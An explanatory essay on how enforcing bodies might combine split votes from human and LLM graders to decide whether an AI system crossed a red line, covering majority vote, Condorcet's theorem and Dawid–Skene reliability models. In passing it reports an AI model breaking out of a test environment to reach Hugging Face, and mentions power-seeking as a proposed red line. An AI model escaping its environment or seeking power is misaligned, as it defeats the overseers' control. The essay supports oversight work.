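# Aggregating Disagreeing Graders and Adjudicating Split Judgments of AI Harm

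## What graders decide and why they split

Companies, regulators and researchers often ask several people or language models whether something an AI system produced is dangerous. Each person or model giving a judgment is a grader, and a language model in that role is an LLM judge. The item they judge is usually a single response from a model, but sometimes an incident in which a system did something it should not have. Graders often disagree about the same item. For many purposes this hardly matters because someone can average the answers, but it matters a great deal when a rule forbids something outright and a body has to decide, yes or no, whether an AI system did it.

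### Red lines, and what has come of the call for them

Such an outright prohibition is usually called a red line. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety and a nonprofit called The Future Society, defines a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Maria Ressa, a Nobel peace laureate, announced the appeal at the United Nations in September 2025, according to a French Center for AI Safety press release (2025). Its signatories, who now include more than 300 prominent people, asked governments to agree on international red lines, with working enforcement, by the end of 2026.

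Some red lines concern what people do with AI, such as giving a system the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Others concern what a system does, whatever its user asks for. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives an example from biology: a model must never give an unauthorised user "detailed, actionable assistance" of the kind that goes into real bioweapons. A grader applying this rule has to decide how much detail is too much and who would have to be able to act on it. The organisers of the Global Call list their own examples but endorse none, and leave the exact wording to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

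By early December 2026 governments had not reached the agreement, and most of the year's diplomacy had focused on other matters. The organisers had hoped that the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July with participants from nearly 170 states, would end with a document setting out clear and verifiable red lines. Yohannes Ayalew, José-Miguel Bello y Villarino and Fleur Johns reviewed the statements for EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) and found little common ground on principles. The EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights in its statement. Access to the technology was the recurring theme. The next session is in May 2027.

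In September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, was still asking the countries that host AI development to agree on red lines. "Where is the action?" he said, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Two weeks later 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a statement published on the Finnish president's website. They want UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. No American or Chinese leader signed. The next day President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States would reject any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

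The November meetings went much the same way. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies promised a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models but named no red line. The French Center for AI Safety thought the declaration was too weak, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). UN-backed talks on lethal autonomous weapons, one of the Global Call's own examples, ended with an agreement to talk for two more years, according to the Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Two days later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, as reported in Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That timeline runs past the Global Call's deadline.

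For now, the red lines that bind anyone are mostly regional or private, such as the practices the EU's AI Act bans or the thresholds Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set for their own models. The weaker international proposals have the same problem a treaty would, because somebody must determine that a model has crossed a threshold before any institution can convene states over it.

### How a finding differs from a label

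A finding is a body's yes-or-no conclusion about whether a system crossed a red line. People who work on AI collect judgments of harm in large numbers, but nearly always for other purposes, and some habits that work well for those purposes do not work for findings.

A company that wants a classifier to catch dangerous answers pays graders to label thousands of examples, then trains the classifier on them. Some labels will be wrong, but the classifier can usually still learn if the errors are scattered and not too many. The labels need not be binary, since a learning algorithm can use 0.56 as well as 1. A single error also has little effect on a benchmark score. If a model answers 1,000 test questions and the grader misjudges one, the score changes by a tenth of a percentage point.

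A finding often concerns a single item, so there are no other items to average over. The essay on the OECD's site gives a good argument for why one item can matter so much. People who want to get around a model's safeguards search hard for a prompt that works, so the essay argues that a low error rate in testing is not enough and the model has to behave for essentially every input. A model might refuse 999 of 1,000 weapons requests and earn an excellent benchmark score, but still have crossed the line by answering the other one.

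A finding may also force a developer to withdraw a model or pay a penalty. Nobody appeals a training label, but a developer will probably want to contest a finding by questioning who the graders were, how they interpreted the rule, and why some of them disagreed. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Stanciuc noted that fifteen state attorneys general demanded the preservation of evidence, so the incident became a legal matter even though no treaty was involved.

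### Measuring how graders err

A body is wrong when it finds a breach where there was none (a false finding) or finds no breach where there was one (a missed breach).

Individual graders err in the same two directions, and two terms from medical testing describe how often they avoid each error. Sensitivity is the share of true breaches that a grader calls breaches, and specificity is the share of non-breaches the grader calls non-breaches. Neither means much alone, since a grader who votes breach on everything has perfect sensitivity and zero specificity.

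One also needs the prior, the probability of a breach before any votes are counted. It depends on how items reach the graders. A random audit of chatbot traffic will turn up almost no breaches, while a file that a whistleblower put together may well contain one.

The prior affects how often a flag is correct more than people tend to expect. Suppose a grader with sensitivity 0.8 and specificity 0.9 judges 1,000 responses, of which 50 are breaches, a prior of 5%. The grader catches 40 of the 50 breaches and also flags a tenth of the 950 harmless responses, or 95. Only 40 of the 135 flagged responses, about 30%, are breaches, so most of the flags are wrong even though the grader is fairly good. With prior *p*, sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, the probability that a flagged response is a breach is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)).

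All of this assumes there is a true answer to check the grader against. Doctors can often establish later whether a patient who had a blood test had the disease, but the only way to check a judgment about whether an answer gave "substantial help" towards a weapon may be to ask more graders.

Researchers without an answer key often report agreement between graders instead of accuracy. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, takes the rate at which two graders agree, subtracts the rate at which they would agree by chance given how often each votes breach, and divides by the largest value this difference could have. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. But two graders who learned from the same mistaken manual can score 1 and both be wrong, and a score near 0 doesn't show which of them, if either, is right.

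### Where splits come from

Some splits come from carelessness. A grader on the two-hundredth transcript of the day may skim a long answer and miss the paragraph that mattered. A lack of expertise can look the same, but more time would not fix it. A grader with no laboratory training may see the name of an alarming pathogen and vote breach, where a microbiologist would recognise material from a first-year textbook. The same grader may also pass an answer in which seemingly routine advice about equipment gets the user past the step where amateurs usually fail.

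An unclear rule can divide graders who are both careful and expert. One of the Global Call's examples would prohibit the deployment of systems that "facilitate" the development of weapons of mass destruction. One grader might apply this to any answer that saves a weapon-maker time, while another might count only help that the person could not have found in a library. The OECD essay discusses a harder case, a red line against "power-seeking" by an AI system. It raises the question of whether the term covers a persuasive reply, or acquiring more computing power to finish a harmless task for a user. It proposes defining power-seeking as an action that leaves the system with a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in the future. That definition is better, but graders could still disagree about what counts as "substantially" greater.

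Graders may split on a borderline item even when they read the rule the same way. For example, they may all take the rule to forbid answers that cover most of what a novice would be missing, and then have to grade an answer that covers roughly half. The OECD essay describes a rule as two boundaries, one where behaviour is definitely acceptable and one where it is definitely unacceptable, and predicts that case studies will narrow the grey area between them until the remaining ambiguity is negligible. This seems optimistic because items don't fall at random, so a narrower grey area may still contain many of them. A developer who wants a model to be as helpful as the rules allow will tune it to answer right up to the line, and a user with bad intentions will phrase questions to land just short of it.

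Graders may also differ in their values. Two graders can agree on what an answer contains and what it would let a novice do, but still disagree about how much risk is tolerable. More evidence about the answer will not resolve that disagreement. For example, one grader might care a lot about open scientific discussion and call help "substantial" only when the danger is plain, while the other thinks any added chance of mass death is too much.

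Partisan interest can also split graders. A grader may work for the company that built the model or for a competitor. If governments nominate the graders, the countries that host AI development will presumably nominate some of them, and those graders will judge companies that matter to their own economies. An LLM judge raises a similar worry when its maker also made the accused model.

These causes can occur together, and it takes separate tests to tell them apart. They also differ in how clearly they involve error. The grader who skimmed the transcript missed something in it, so it makes sense to count that against the grader's sensitivity. It is much less clear that either of the two graders with different values made a mistake.

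### Nine graders, five to four

Few red lines have as much agreement behind them as the one against AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The organisers of the Global Call report that it was one of six domains that came up independently in every workshop they held, and they see this as a potential convergence on what is unacceptable. People who attend workshops on red lines are not a random sample. Even so, suppose the convergence is real and states have agreed on a rule that no AI system may give a user substantial help towards a mass-casualty weapon.

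The enforcing body receives a transcript in which a model answers a user's technical questions. It asks nine graders whether the model's answer is a breach. Five say it is and four say it isn't. Each grader has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and the prior probability of a breach is 5%. These numbers are made up, and they make the problem easier by assuming that all nine graders are equally good and that the body knows how good they are.

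Five of the nine graders called the answer a breach, which is a surprising result whether or not it was one. One would expect about one such vote if the answer was harmless and about seven if it was a breach. The body must still find either a breach or no breach. If it wrongly finds a breach, a developer may lose a product over a harmless answer, and other developers may respond by making their models refuse ordinary chemistry questions. If it wrongly finds no breach, the model stays in use with the same weakness in its safeguards.

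There are four main positions on what the body should do. The simplest is to let a majority, or some larger quota, decide. Statisticians who distrust a plain count would model how reliable each grader is and use that with the votes to estimate the probability of a breach. Others think a split vote should be adjudicated instead of counted, either by having the graders discuss the item or by handing it to senior experts. Some researchers would record the 5 to 4 vote and the reasons on each side, even if the body must also answer yes or no.

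## The case for majority vote

Five of the nine graders in the example voted for a breach, so under simple majority the body finds one, overruling four competent people. The case for doing this is that if graders are fairly reliable and make their mistakes independently, a majority of them will be right more often than any of them alone. Nicolas de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published this argument in 1785, and it is still the best one for majority vote.

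### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet assumed that the question has a correct answer regardless of how people vote, and that each voter has the same better-than-even chance of getting it right. He also assumed that errors are independent, meaning that whatever the correct answer is, knowing that one voter was wrong doesn't help predict whether another was. If all this holds, a majority of an odd number of voters is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right rises toward 100% as more voters join.

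The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. A coin that lands heads 70% of the time will often land tails on a single toss, but in 1,000 tosses it will almost never land tails more often than heads.

Small panels also benefit from adding graders. Suppose two graders join a panel with an odd number of members. They can change the result only if the panel had split by one vote and they both vote against the majority. They correct an error if the right answer was one vote behind and they both vote for it, and they introduce an error if it was one vote ahead and they both vote against it. In either case the enlarged panel splits by one vote, with the right answer ahead after a correction and behind after a new error. The two cases are otherwise symmetric, so if each grader is right with probability *p* and wrong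 with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, a correction is *p*/*q* times as likely as a new error. Adding graders therefore helps whenever *p* is above one half.

The probability that a majority of nine graders is right is the sum of the probabilities that exactly five, six, seven, eight or nine of them are right. The probability for exactly *k* graders is the number of ways to choose *k* graders from nine, times *p*^*k* × *q*^(9 − *k*). If each grader is right 70% of the time (*p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.3), the total is 90%. The table gives the same calculation for other panels.

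| Each grader is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 9 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% | 27% | 15% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% of the time | 78% | 90% | 98% |
| 80% of the time | 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Most flags from the graders described earlier were wrong when 50 of 1,000 responses were breaches. If the graders' errors were independent, a majority vote of nine such graders would catch 49 of the 50 breaches and flag about one harmless response. The body would get this improvement without any training, statistics or discussion.

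These figures are averages over every item a panel might see, but the body in the example has a 5 to 4 vote. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) gives the probability that a majority is right when it wins by *d* votes: 1 / (1 + (*q*/*p*)^*d*). If graders are right 70% of the time, a 7 to 2 majority is right about 99% of the time. A 5 to 4 majority is right only 70% of the time, the same as one grader, because four votes on each side cancel out and leave a single vote. About a quarter of all items would split 5 to 4. The majority would be right 97% of the time on the rest, which brings the average to 90%.

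### When more graders make things worse

The top row of the table shows the theorem's reverse case. If graders are right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding more graders lowers that figure further.

Graders who are usually right can still do worse than chance on a particular kind of item. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is to be expected when the evidence is misleading. For example, most graders without the right training will pass a weapons answer that looks like routine laboratory advice, and a larger panel of similar graders will pass it more reliably.

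A grader's overall accuracy can also hide the problem when breaches are rare. Suppose each of nine graders catches only 40% of breaches but clears 99% of harmless answers. If 5% of answers are breaches, each grader is right 96% of the time. Yet a majority of the nine would catch only 27% of breaches, fewer than any one of them would catch alone. A body that wants to rely on Condorcet's theorem therefore has to check that its graders do better than chance on known breaches and, separately, on known non-breaches.

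### Equal treatment and a count anyone can check

Another argument for majority vote does not depend on there being a correct answer. In *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, Kenneth May (1952) proved that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions. It must give a result for every possible set of votes, even if that result is a tie. It must treat voters alike, so that if two graders swapped votes, the result would stay the same. It must treat the options alike, so that if every grader switched sides, the result would switch too. And it must respond to changes of mind, so that if the vote is tied and one grader moves towards breach, the result becomes breach.

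A body that uses another rule therefore gives up at least one of these conditions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, weighted votes treat voters unequally, and a rule that requires two thirds of the votes for one option treats the options unequally.

May's four conditions suit a fair election, but it is less clear that a body judging breaches should want all of them. Voters have some claim to an equal say because they have to live with the result. Graders are there to get the answer right, so if one of them is much better at it, equality seems a poor reason to ignore that. "Breach" and "no breach" have no claim to equal treatment either, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the presumption of innocence as a possible reason to favour one side. The conditions are more persuasive when graders split over values, such as how much risk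 is tolerable, because then nobody can show that one grader is more accurate than another.

The practical advantages of majority vote probably matter more to an enforcing body than May's theorem does. The body can announce the rule before it sees any case, and anyone who can read the votes can check the count. A developer that loses 5 to 4 under a weighted system could spend months disputing why one grader's vote counted for 1.4 and another's for 0.8. Simple majority has no weights to dispute, but the developer can still object to the choice of graders. That objection may be more serious, since whoever appoints five of the nine can decide every case.

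### Majority votes in AI safety evaluation

AI safety researchers often use majority votes, usually with LLM judges, which can grade far more responses than people can. One reason to use a majority vote is that relying on a single judge can change a study's result. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested a patch meant to restore safe behaviour in models that had lost some of it through further training. They labelled each response by a majority vote of three LLM judges. When they relabelled the same responses with only one judge, the patch's measured effect on safety sometimes switched from improvement to deterioration, or the reverse.

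This is a good reason not to trust one judge, but it doesn't show that the majority was right. The three judges all agreed on only 22.4% of 275,966 graded rows, whereas three coin flips would all match 25% of the time. The comparison is rough because the researchers needed a rule for ties, which suggests that some items had more than two possible labels. Condorcet's theorem gives little reason to trust the majority if each judge is barely more accurate than chance.

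Agreement was much higher in *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025), which tests models that take sound and images as well as text. Five LLM judges voted on whether each response was harmful. They were unanimous on 65.8% of responses, split 4 to 1 on 22.6% and 3 to 2 on 11.6%. Three people also labeled a sample of 500 responses, and the LLM majority matched the human majority on harmfulness 89.6% of the time.

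This agreement rate is respectable, although it compares one vote with another. Pan and colleagues examined 39 disagreements over harmfulness (their agreement rate implies 52) and attributed only 12.8% to clear mistakes by the LLM judges. Most concerned borderline severity, and about a quarter involved cultural context. For training a classifier, one would want errors to be scattered at random, but these clustered near the threshold for harm, where a body judging breaches would decide many of its cases.

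Adding judges does not always bring a panel closer to expert judgment. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) compared four LLM judges with clinicians on 50 items and found that "more judges was not more valid". The sample is small, and the tie rule may explain part of the result, because the panel counted 2 to 2 ties in the medical model's favour.

### What happens to the split items

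Researchers differ on how to treat close votes. Han and Takahashi let 2 to 1 majorities stand. *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, did the same where its labelling used three human votes, and sent only the 4.2% of cases without a majority to a senior researcher. Pan and colleagues sent every 3 to 2 split to manual review, so the vote settled only the easier items.

Other researchers discard the hard items. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) wanted to train small, fast classifiers to recognise harmful responses, so they had seven automated judges label about 563,000 responses. The judges agreed poorly (kappa 0.23), partly because some looked for compliance with a harmful request while others looked for text that fell into a listed category of harm. To make a cleaner dataset, the researchers kept a response as safe only if no judge called it harmful, and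 as harmful only if at least five did. Discarding the rest left about 307,000 responses and raised kappa to 0.805.

Kappa was bound to rise, because the filter removes disagreements and kappa measures agreement. When Jeon and colleagues applied a similar filter to their test data, one classifier's F1 score rose from 0.547 to 0.800. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful items caught.) The researchers took this as a sign that noisy labels were limiting the classifiers' performance. That may be true, but some of the increase must have come from the filter making the test easier.

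The filter is reasonable for training a classifier. A company with half a million examples can discard the confusing ones, and the classifier may learn better without them. But a body that must rule on a particular answer can't discard it when the graders split. Under this filter, a majority of four votes out of seven for harm would produce no label, and neither would five out of nine.

If the body declines to rule, the model stays in use, which for most purposes amounts to a finding of no breach that the body doesn't have to defend. Developers would also learn that they face no penalty for answers that divide the graders, and some would presumably tune their models accordingly.

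*AURA-Eval* (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice risks, dropped only eight of 251 sampled items after human grading. Four had an ambiguous scenario with no clear user request, and four allowed more than one defensible label. A benchmark loses little by dropping such items, but an enforcing body needs an answer when a developer's lawyer argues that more than one label is defensible. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) keeps such items as examples of ambiguity. This preserves the minority's view but does not settle whether a breach occurred.

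A body might choose judges because they scored well on a benchmark, but if filtering removed the items on which graders split, the score provides little evidence of how those judges will do on a 5 to 4 case.

### When simple majority is the best rule

Simple majority is the most accurate way to combine the votes if the graders are equally skilled, their errors are independent, and a breach was as likely as not beforehand. If wrongly finding a breach is also as bad as missing one, majority vote is the best rule to use. All of these conditions could fail in a red-line case.

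Majority vote can still be the best rule when graders differ somewhat in skill. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* (1986) gives the exact conditions under which the best weighted vote produces the same results as an unweighted one. For example, suppose a panel has one microbiologist and two generalists who are each right 70% of the time. If the microbiologist is right 80% of the time, the majority is right slightly more often, at 83%. But if the microbiologist is right 90% of the time, the majority is right only 87% of the time, so the panel would do better to follow the microbiologist alone.

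It is hard to get independent errors from graders who read the same transcript, and harder when the graders are LLM judges with similar training. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three classifiers that identified speakers at council meetings and that all ran on the same model. Individually, the classifiers were right 84.7%, 85.2% and 86.7% of the time, and their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time.

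The 70% figure for a 5 to 4 vote assumes that the odds of a breach were even before anyone voted, which is unlikely for most items. With a prior of 5%, the same graders' 5 to 4 vote for breach leaves only an 11% chance that there was one. The body would need seven of nine votes for breach before a breach became more likely than not.

The two kinds of error are probably not equally harmful either. Wrongly withdrawing a chatbot harms its developer and users, but missing a breach could leave in use a model that helps people make biological weapons. If a missed breach is worse, the body should require fewer votes for a finding, whereas a low prior is a reason to require more. In this example, the two considerations cancel out if a missed breach is exactly 19 times as bad as a false finding, and five votes of nine is then the right threshold. But a body that picks simple majority without estimating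 either the prior or the relative harm of the two errors has no reason to think the considerations cancel out.

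## The case for modelling each grader's reliability

Majority vote counts every vote equally, even when the enforcing body knows that one grader misses half of all breaches and another misses hardly any. A body that knows its graders' error rates can combine them with the prior to calculate how likely a breach is, given the votes. If it doesn't know the error rates, it can sometimes estimate them from the votes on a large set of past items, without knowing which of those items were breaches.

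### From votes to a probability

The calculation is easiest in odds, meaning the probability of a breach divided by the probability of no breach. A prior of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Each vote multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that vote if there was a breach, divided by its probability if there was none. For a grader with sensitivity *s* and specificity *c*, a vote for breach multiplies the odds by *s*/(1 − *c*), and a vote against multiplies them by (1 − *s*)/*c*. Multiplying several graders' ratios assumes conditional independence, the same independence of errors that Condorcet's theorem requires.

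The nine graders who split 5 to 4 over the weapons transcript each had a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. Each vote for breach multiplies the odds of a breach by 0.8/0.1 = 8, and each vote against multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. The nine votes multiply the odds by about 80, which raises prior odds of 1 to 19 to about 4.2 to 1, an 81% chance of a breach. The same split left only an 11% chance when the graders were right 70% of the time on breaches and non-breaches alike. These nine graders rarely raise a false alarm but miss a fifth of breaches, so four misses are much more likely than five false alarms.

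The method can also overrule a majority. Suppose one grader, with sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, votes for breach, and two graders with 0.6 on both measures vote against. A majority vote finds no breach. The likelihood ratios are 19 for the strong grader and 2/3 for each weak one, and their product is about 8.4. The probability of a breach is then about 89% with an even prior and about 31% with a prior of 5%.

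Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a weighted vote, a result Nitzan and Paroush published in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). The best weight for a grader who is right with probability *p* on both kinds of item is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A grader who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.94 and one who is right 60% gets 0.41, so it takes eight of the weaker graders to outvote the stronger one. A grader who is right half the time gets zero weight. A grader who is right less often than that gets a negative weight because, as *Online Mixture of Experts* (2025) points out, the votes of a consistently wrong expert can be reversed.

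A panel also does better to follow the microbiologist who is right 90% of the time than to let two generalists outvote her, because her weight is 2.2 and theirs add up to only 1.7. *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision* sets out when the best rule is to follow a single expert and when it is to take a weighted or deliberately biased vote.

Automated graders can differ by far more than this. In June 2026 researchers compared four automated safety judges with the majority label of human graders on 596 AI responses. A dedicated safety classifier had a sensitivity of 0.97, and about 84% of its flags were correct. For three general-purpose LLM judges, 81% to 94% of flags were correct, but sensitivity ranged from 0.06 to 0.65. A judge that catches only 6% of breaches votes "no breach" on nearly everything, so its "no breach" vote should lower the odds of a breach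 by at most 6%, yet a majority vote gives it the same weight as any other grader's vote.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each grader's error rates from the votes alone. In their example, several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different answers, and no one can look up the true one. Their method is the original latent-truth model, which treats the correct answer as unobserved and estimates it together with the error rates.

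In the model for yes-or-no votes, each item is a breach with probability *p*. Each grader has their own *s* and *c*, and votes for breach with probability *s* if the item is a breach and 1 − *c* if it isn't. For a given item, let *A* be the probability of its votes if it is a breach, which is the product of *s* for every grader who voted for breach and 1 − *s* for every grader who voted against. Let *B* be the probability of the same votes if it is not a breach, which is the product of 1 − *c* for every vote for breach and *c* for every vote against. The overall probability of the item's votes is *pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*. The likelihood is the product of this quantity over all items, and Dawid and Skene look for the values of *p* and of each grader's *s* and *c* that maximize it.

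The difficulty is circular. If the body knew which items were breaches, it could count each grader's errors, and if it knew the error rates, it could work out which items were probably breaches. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm gets around this by starting with a guess and alternating between two steps:

- The expectation step uses the current error rates to calculate each item's probability of being a breach, *m* = *pA* / (*pA* + (1 − *p*)*B*).
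- The maximisation step uses these probabilities to recalculate the error rates. An item with *m* = 0.8 counts as 0.8 of a breach and 0.2 of a non-breach. A grader's new sensitivity is the sum of *m* over the items that the grader called breaches, divided by the sum of *m* over all items. The new specificity is the matching fraction for non-breaches, and the new prior is the average of *m*.

No round can lower the likelihood, and Dawid and Skene describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

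Suppose three graders vote on whether each of six responses is a breach. A common starting guess is that the probability of a breach equals the fraction of graders who voted that the response was one.

| Response | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Starting guess | After one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | breach | breach | breach | 100% | 93% |
| 2 | breach | breach | no | 67% | 83% |
| 3 | breach | breach | no | 67% | 83% |
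| 4 | no | no | no | 0% | 4% |
| 5 | no | no | breach | 33% | 10% |
| 6 | breach | no | no | 33% | 29% |

The starting guesses add up to three breaches and three non-breaches, so the prior is one half. Grader A voted for breach on responses 1, 2, 3 and 6, which count as 2.67 breaches, so A's sensitivity is 2.67/3, or 0.89. A voted against on responses 4 and 5, which count as 1.67 non-breaches, so A's specificity is 1.67/3, or 0.56. The same calculation gives B 0.78 for both, and gives C a sensitivity of 0.44 and a specificity of 0.78.

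The expectation step then updates the probabilities. On response 6, A's vote for breach doubles the odds, B's vote against multiplies them by 0.29 and C's by 0.71, which gives odds of 0.41, or a probability of 29%. Response 5 also has one vote for breach, but A voted against. Since A seldom seems to miss a breach, that vote multiplies the odds by 0.2, and the probability falls to 10%.

Six responses are far too few to run the algorithm until it converges. The estimates look sensible after one round, but over a few dozen rounds they drift to a solution in which A never errs and response 6 is certainly a breach, based on A's vote alone.

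### When votes cannot determine the answer

More items don't help if there are too few graders. Two graders can produce four patterns of votes, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns, the prior and two error rates for each grader, so many combinations of values fit the votes equally well. Three graders give seven numbers for seven unknowns. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives formulas that recover all seven, provided the graders err independently and each does better than chance.

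The model requires graders to do better than chance because votes alone can't determine which of the two groups of items contains the breaches. Swapping the breach and non-breach labels in any solution leaves the likelihood unchanged if the error rates are adjusted to match, so that each sensitivity becomes one minus the old specificity. Statisticians call this problem label switching. The usual remedy is to start from the majority vote and assume that most graders are better than chance.

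If that assumption is false, the algorithm can converge on the wrong answers and assign them high probabilities. Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014), warn that with too many adversarial graders the model "cannot separate the truth from the lies". Honest graders can cause the same failure. If eight of nine consistently mistake a certain kind of weapons answer for routine laboratory advice, the model will rate the microbiologist who objects as the unreliable one.

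Passonneau and Carpenter are otherwise enthusiastic about modelling each grader's reliability. In their study, each worker chose the meaning of a word in a sentence, and some items had labels from up to 25 workers. The model gave most items a confident label, even for words on which trained annotators had agreed poorly, and collecting the data cost less than half as much as the conventional approach. The model also copes well with graders who are consistently bad. It ignores votes that have no connection with the truth, but someone who flags too much may disagree with everybody and still be useful, because a "no breach" vote from that person is strong evidence.

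### Extensions of the model

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a grader is equally reliable on every item of the same kind. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, make the same assumption about radiologists who read scans for cancer, but admit that it is "not entirely true", since some radiologists are especially good at certain lesions. They also replace the single prior with one that depends on the item's features, so a scan with a large, irregular mass can start with higher odds of cancer than a clear one.

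Raykar and colleagues also let the user state in advance how good each expert probably is. Mathematically, this works like adding imaginary items to the expert's record. An organisation that trusts its microbiologist could credit her with catching 19 of 20 imaginary breaches. Her real votes would gradually outweigh these, so the imaginary record matters most when real data are scarce.

GLAD, published in 2009, models the items as well as the graders. It gives each item an easiness *d* and each grader a skill *q*, and sets the probability of a correct vote at 1/(1 + *e*^(−*dq*)). As an item gets harder, *d* falls towards zero and even a skilled grader's chance of voting correctly approaches 50%. A 5 to 4 split may then count as evidence that the item was hard, with little effect on any grader's estimated skill. MACE, published in 2013, accounts for spammers. In this model, a grader sometimes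 judges the item and sometimes ignores it and votes out of habit, and the model estimates how often each happens.

Hierarchical Bayesian versions assume that the graders' error rates come from a common distribution. If most graders have a sensitivity near 0.8, a newcomer who catches all of the first three breaches gets an estimate somewhat above 0.8 instead of 1. These versions also produce a range for each error rate, which would have prevented the absurd certainty about grader A.

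### Comparisons with majority vote

*Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) reported that majority vote outperformed most models of worker reliability on many real crowdsourcing datasets. Models with a full set of error rates for each worker did well mainly when each item had few labels or the labels were poor.

In *STABLEVAL*, Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026) compared majority vote with Dawid and Skene's model and with their own method, which keeps the probabilities as partial credit instead of rounding them to a definite answer. They first used simulated graders, where the true answers are known, and measured the squared error in each AI system's average score. With no adversarial graders, the error was 0.0020 for majority vote and 0.0014 for Dawid–Skene, and with 40% adversarial graders it rose to 0.0084 and 0.0035. Dawid–Skene had the lowest error in every simulation. The partial-credit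 method usually beat majority vote, but did worse with only three labels per item.

The advantage mattered less on real data. In the ConvAbuse dataset, eight people rated conversations with two chatbots for abuse. The raters were unanimous on 78% of the 2,894 responses, and all the methods ranked the two chatbots in the same order. This is a weak test, since there are only two possible orders. On another dataset, where raters were unanimous on just 17% of responses, leaving out some of the raters changed the rankings somewhat less under Dawid–Skene than under majority vote. Stability is useful in a leaderboard, but stable rankings can still be wrong.

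A more pressing question for an enforcing body is how much data the model needs. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, had five LLM judges rate summaries, dialogue replies and translations, combined the ratings in several ways, and compared the results with human ratings. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means the combined ratings rank the items in the same order as the humans did and 0 means no relationship.

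| Items | Average rating, all items | Dawid–Skene, all items | Average rating, 50 items | Dawid–Skene, 50 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 summaries | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.526 | 0.529 |
| 360 dialogue replies | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.668 | 0.678 |
| 19,725 translations | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.402 | 0.399 |

With all the items, Dawid–Skene beat a simple average on every benchmark. With 50 items, most of the gain disappeared, and when Ahn repeated the 50-item test with 30 random panels of five judges, the simple average beat Dawid–Skene on all three benchmarks. Dawid–Skene has to estimate a table of 25 error rates for each judge who rates from 1 to 5, and 50 items provide too little data to do this well. For the summaries, 86% of the cells had fewer than five observations. Ahn's method, which uses far fewer numbers per judge and doesn't allow negative weights, still beat the average with 50 items.

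Each grader's table has only four cells when votes are yes-or-no, so a panel judging breaches might need fewer items than Ahn's judges. But if 5% of items are breaches, 50 items contain only two or three, and half of each grader's table must be estimated from those.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, came closest to the enforcing body's problem by asking how far to trust a panel's verdict on a single item. They used five benchmarks with reference answers and panels of 5 to 17 LLM judges. Majority votes were wrong on 19% to 37% of items, depending on the benchmark. They then looked at the half of the verdicts that seemed safest. When they chose that half by how lopsided the vote was, 10% to 31% of the verdicts were wrong. When they chose it by how certain the Dawid–Skene model was, 9% to 27% were wrong. When they used their own score, SCUR, which also considers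 whether reordering the answers or rewording the rubric changes the judges' verdicts, 6% to 24% were wrong.

The Dawid–Skene probability was a slightly better guide than the margin of the vote on most of the benchmarks. A body that withdrew products based on the half of these verdicts that looked most reliable would still make many mistakes.

### One case and few breaches

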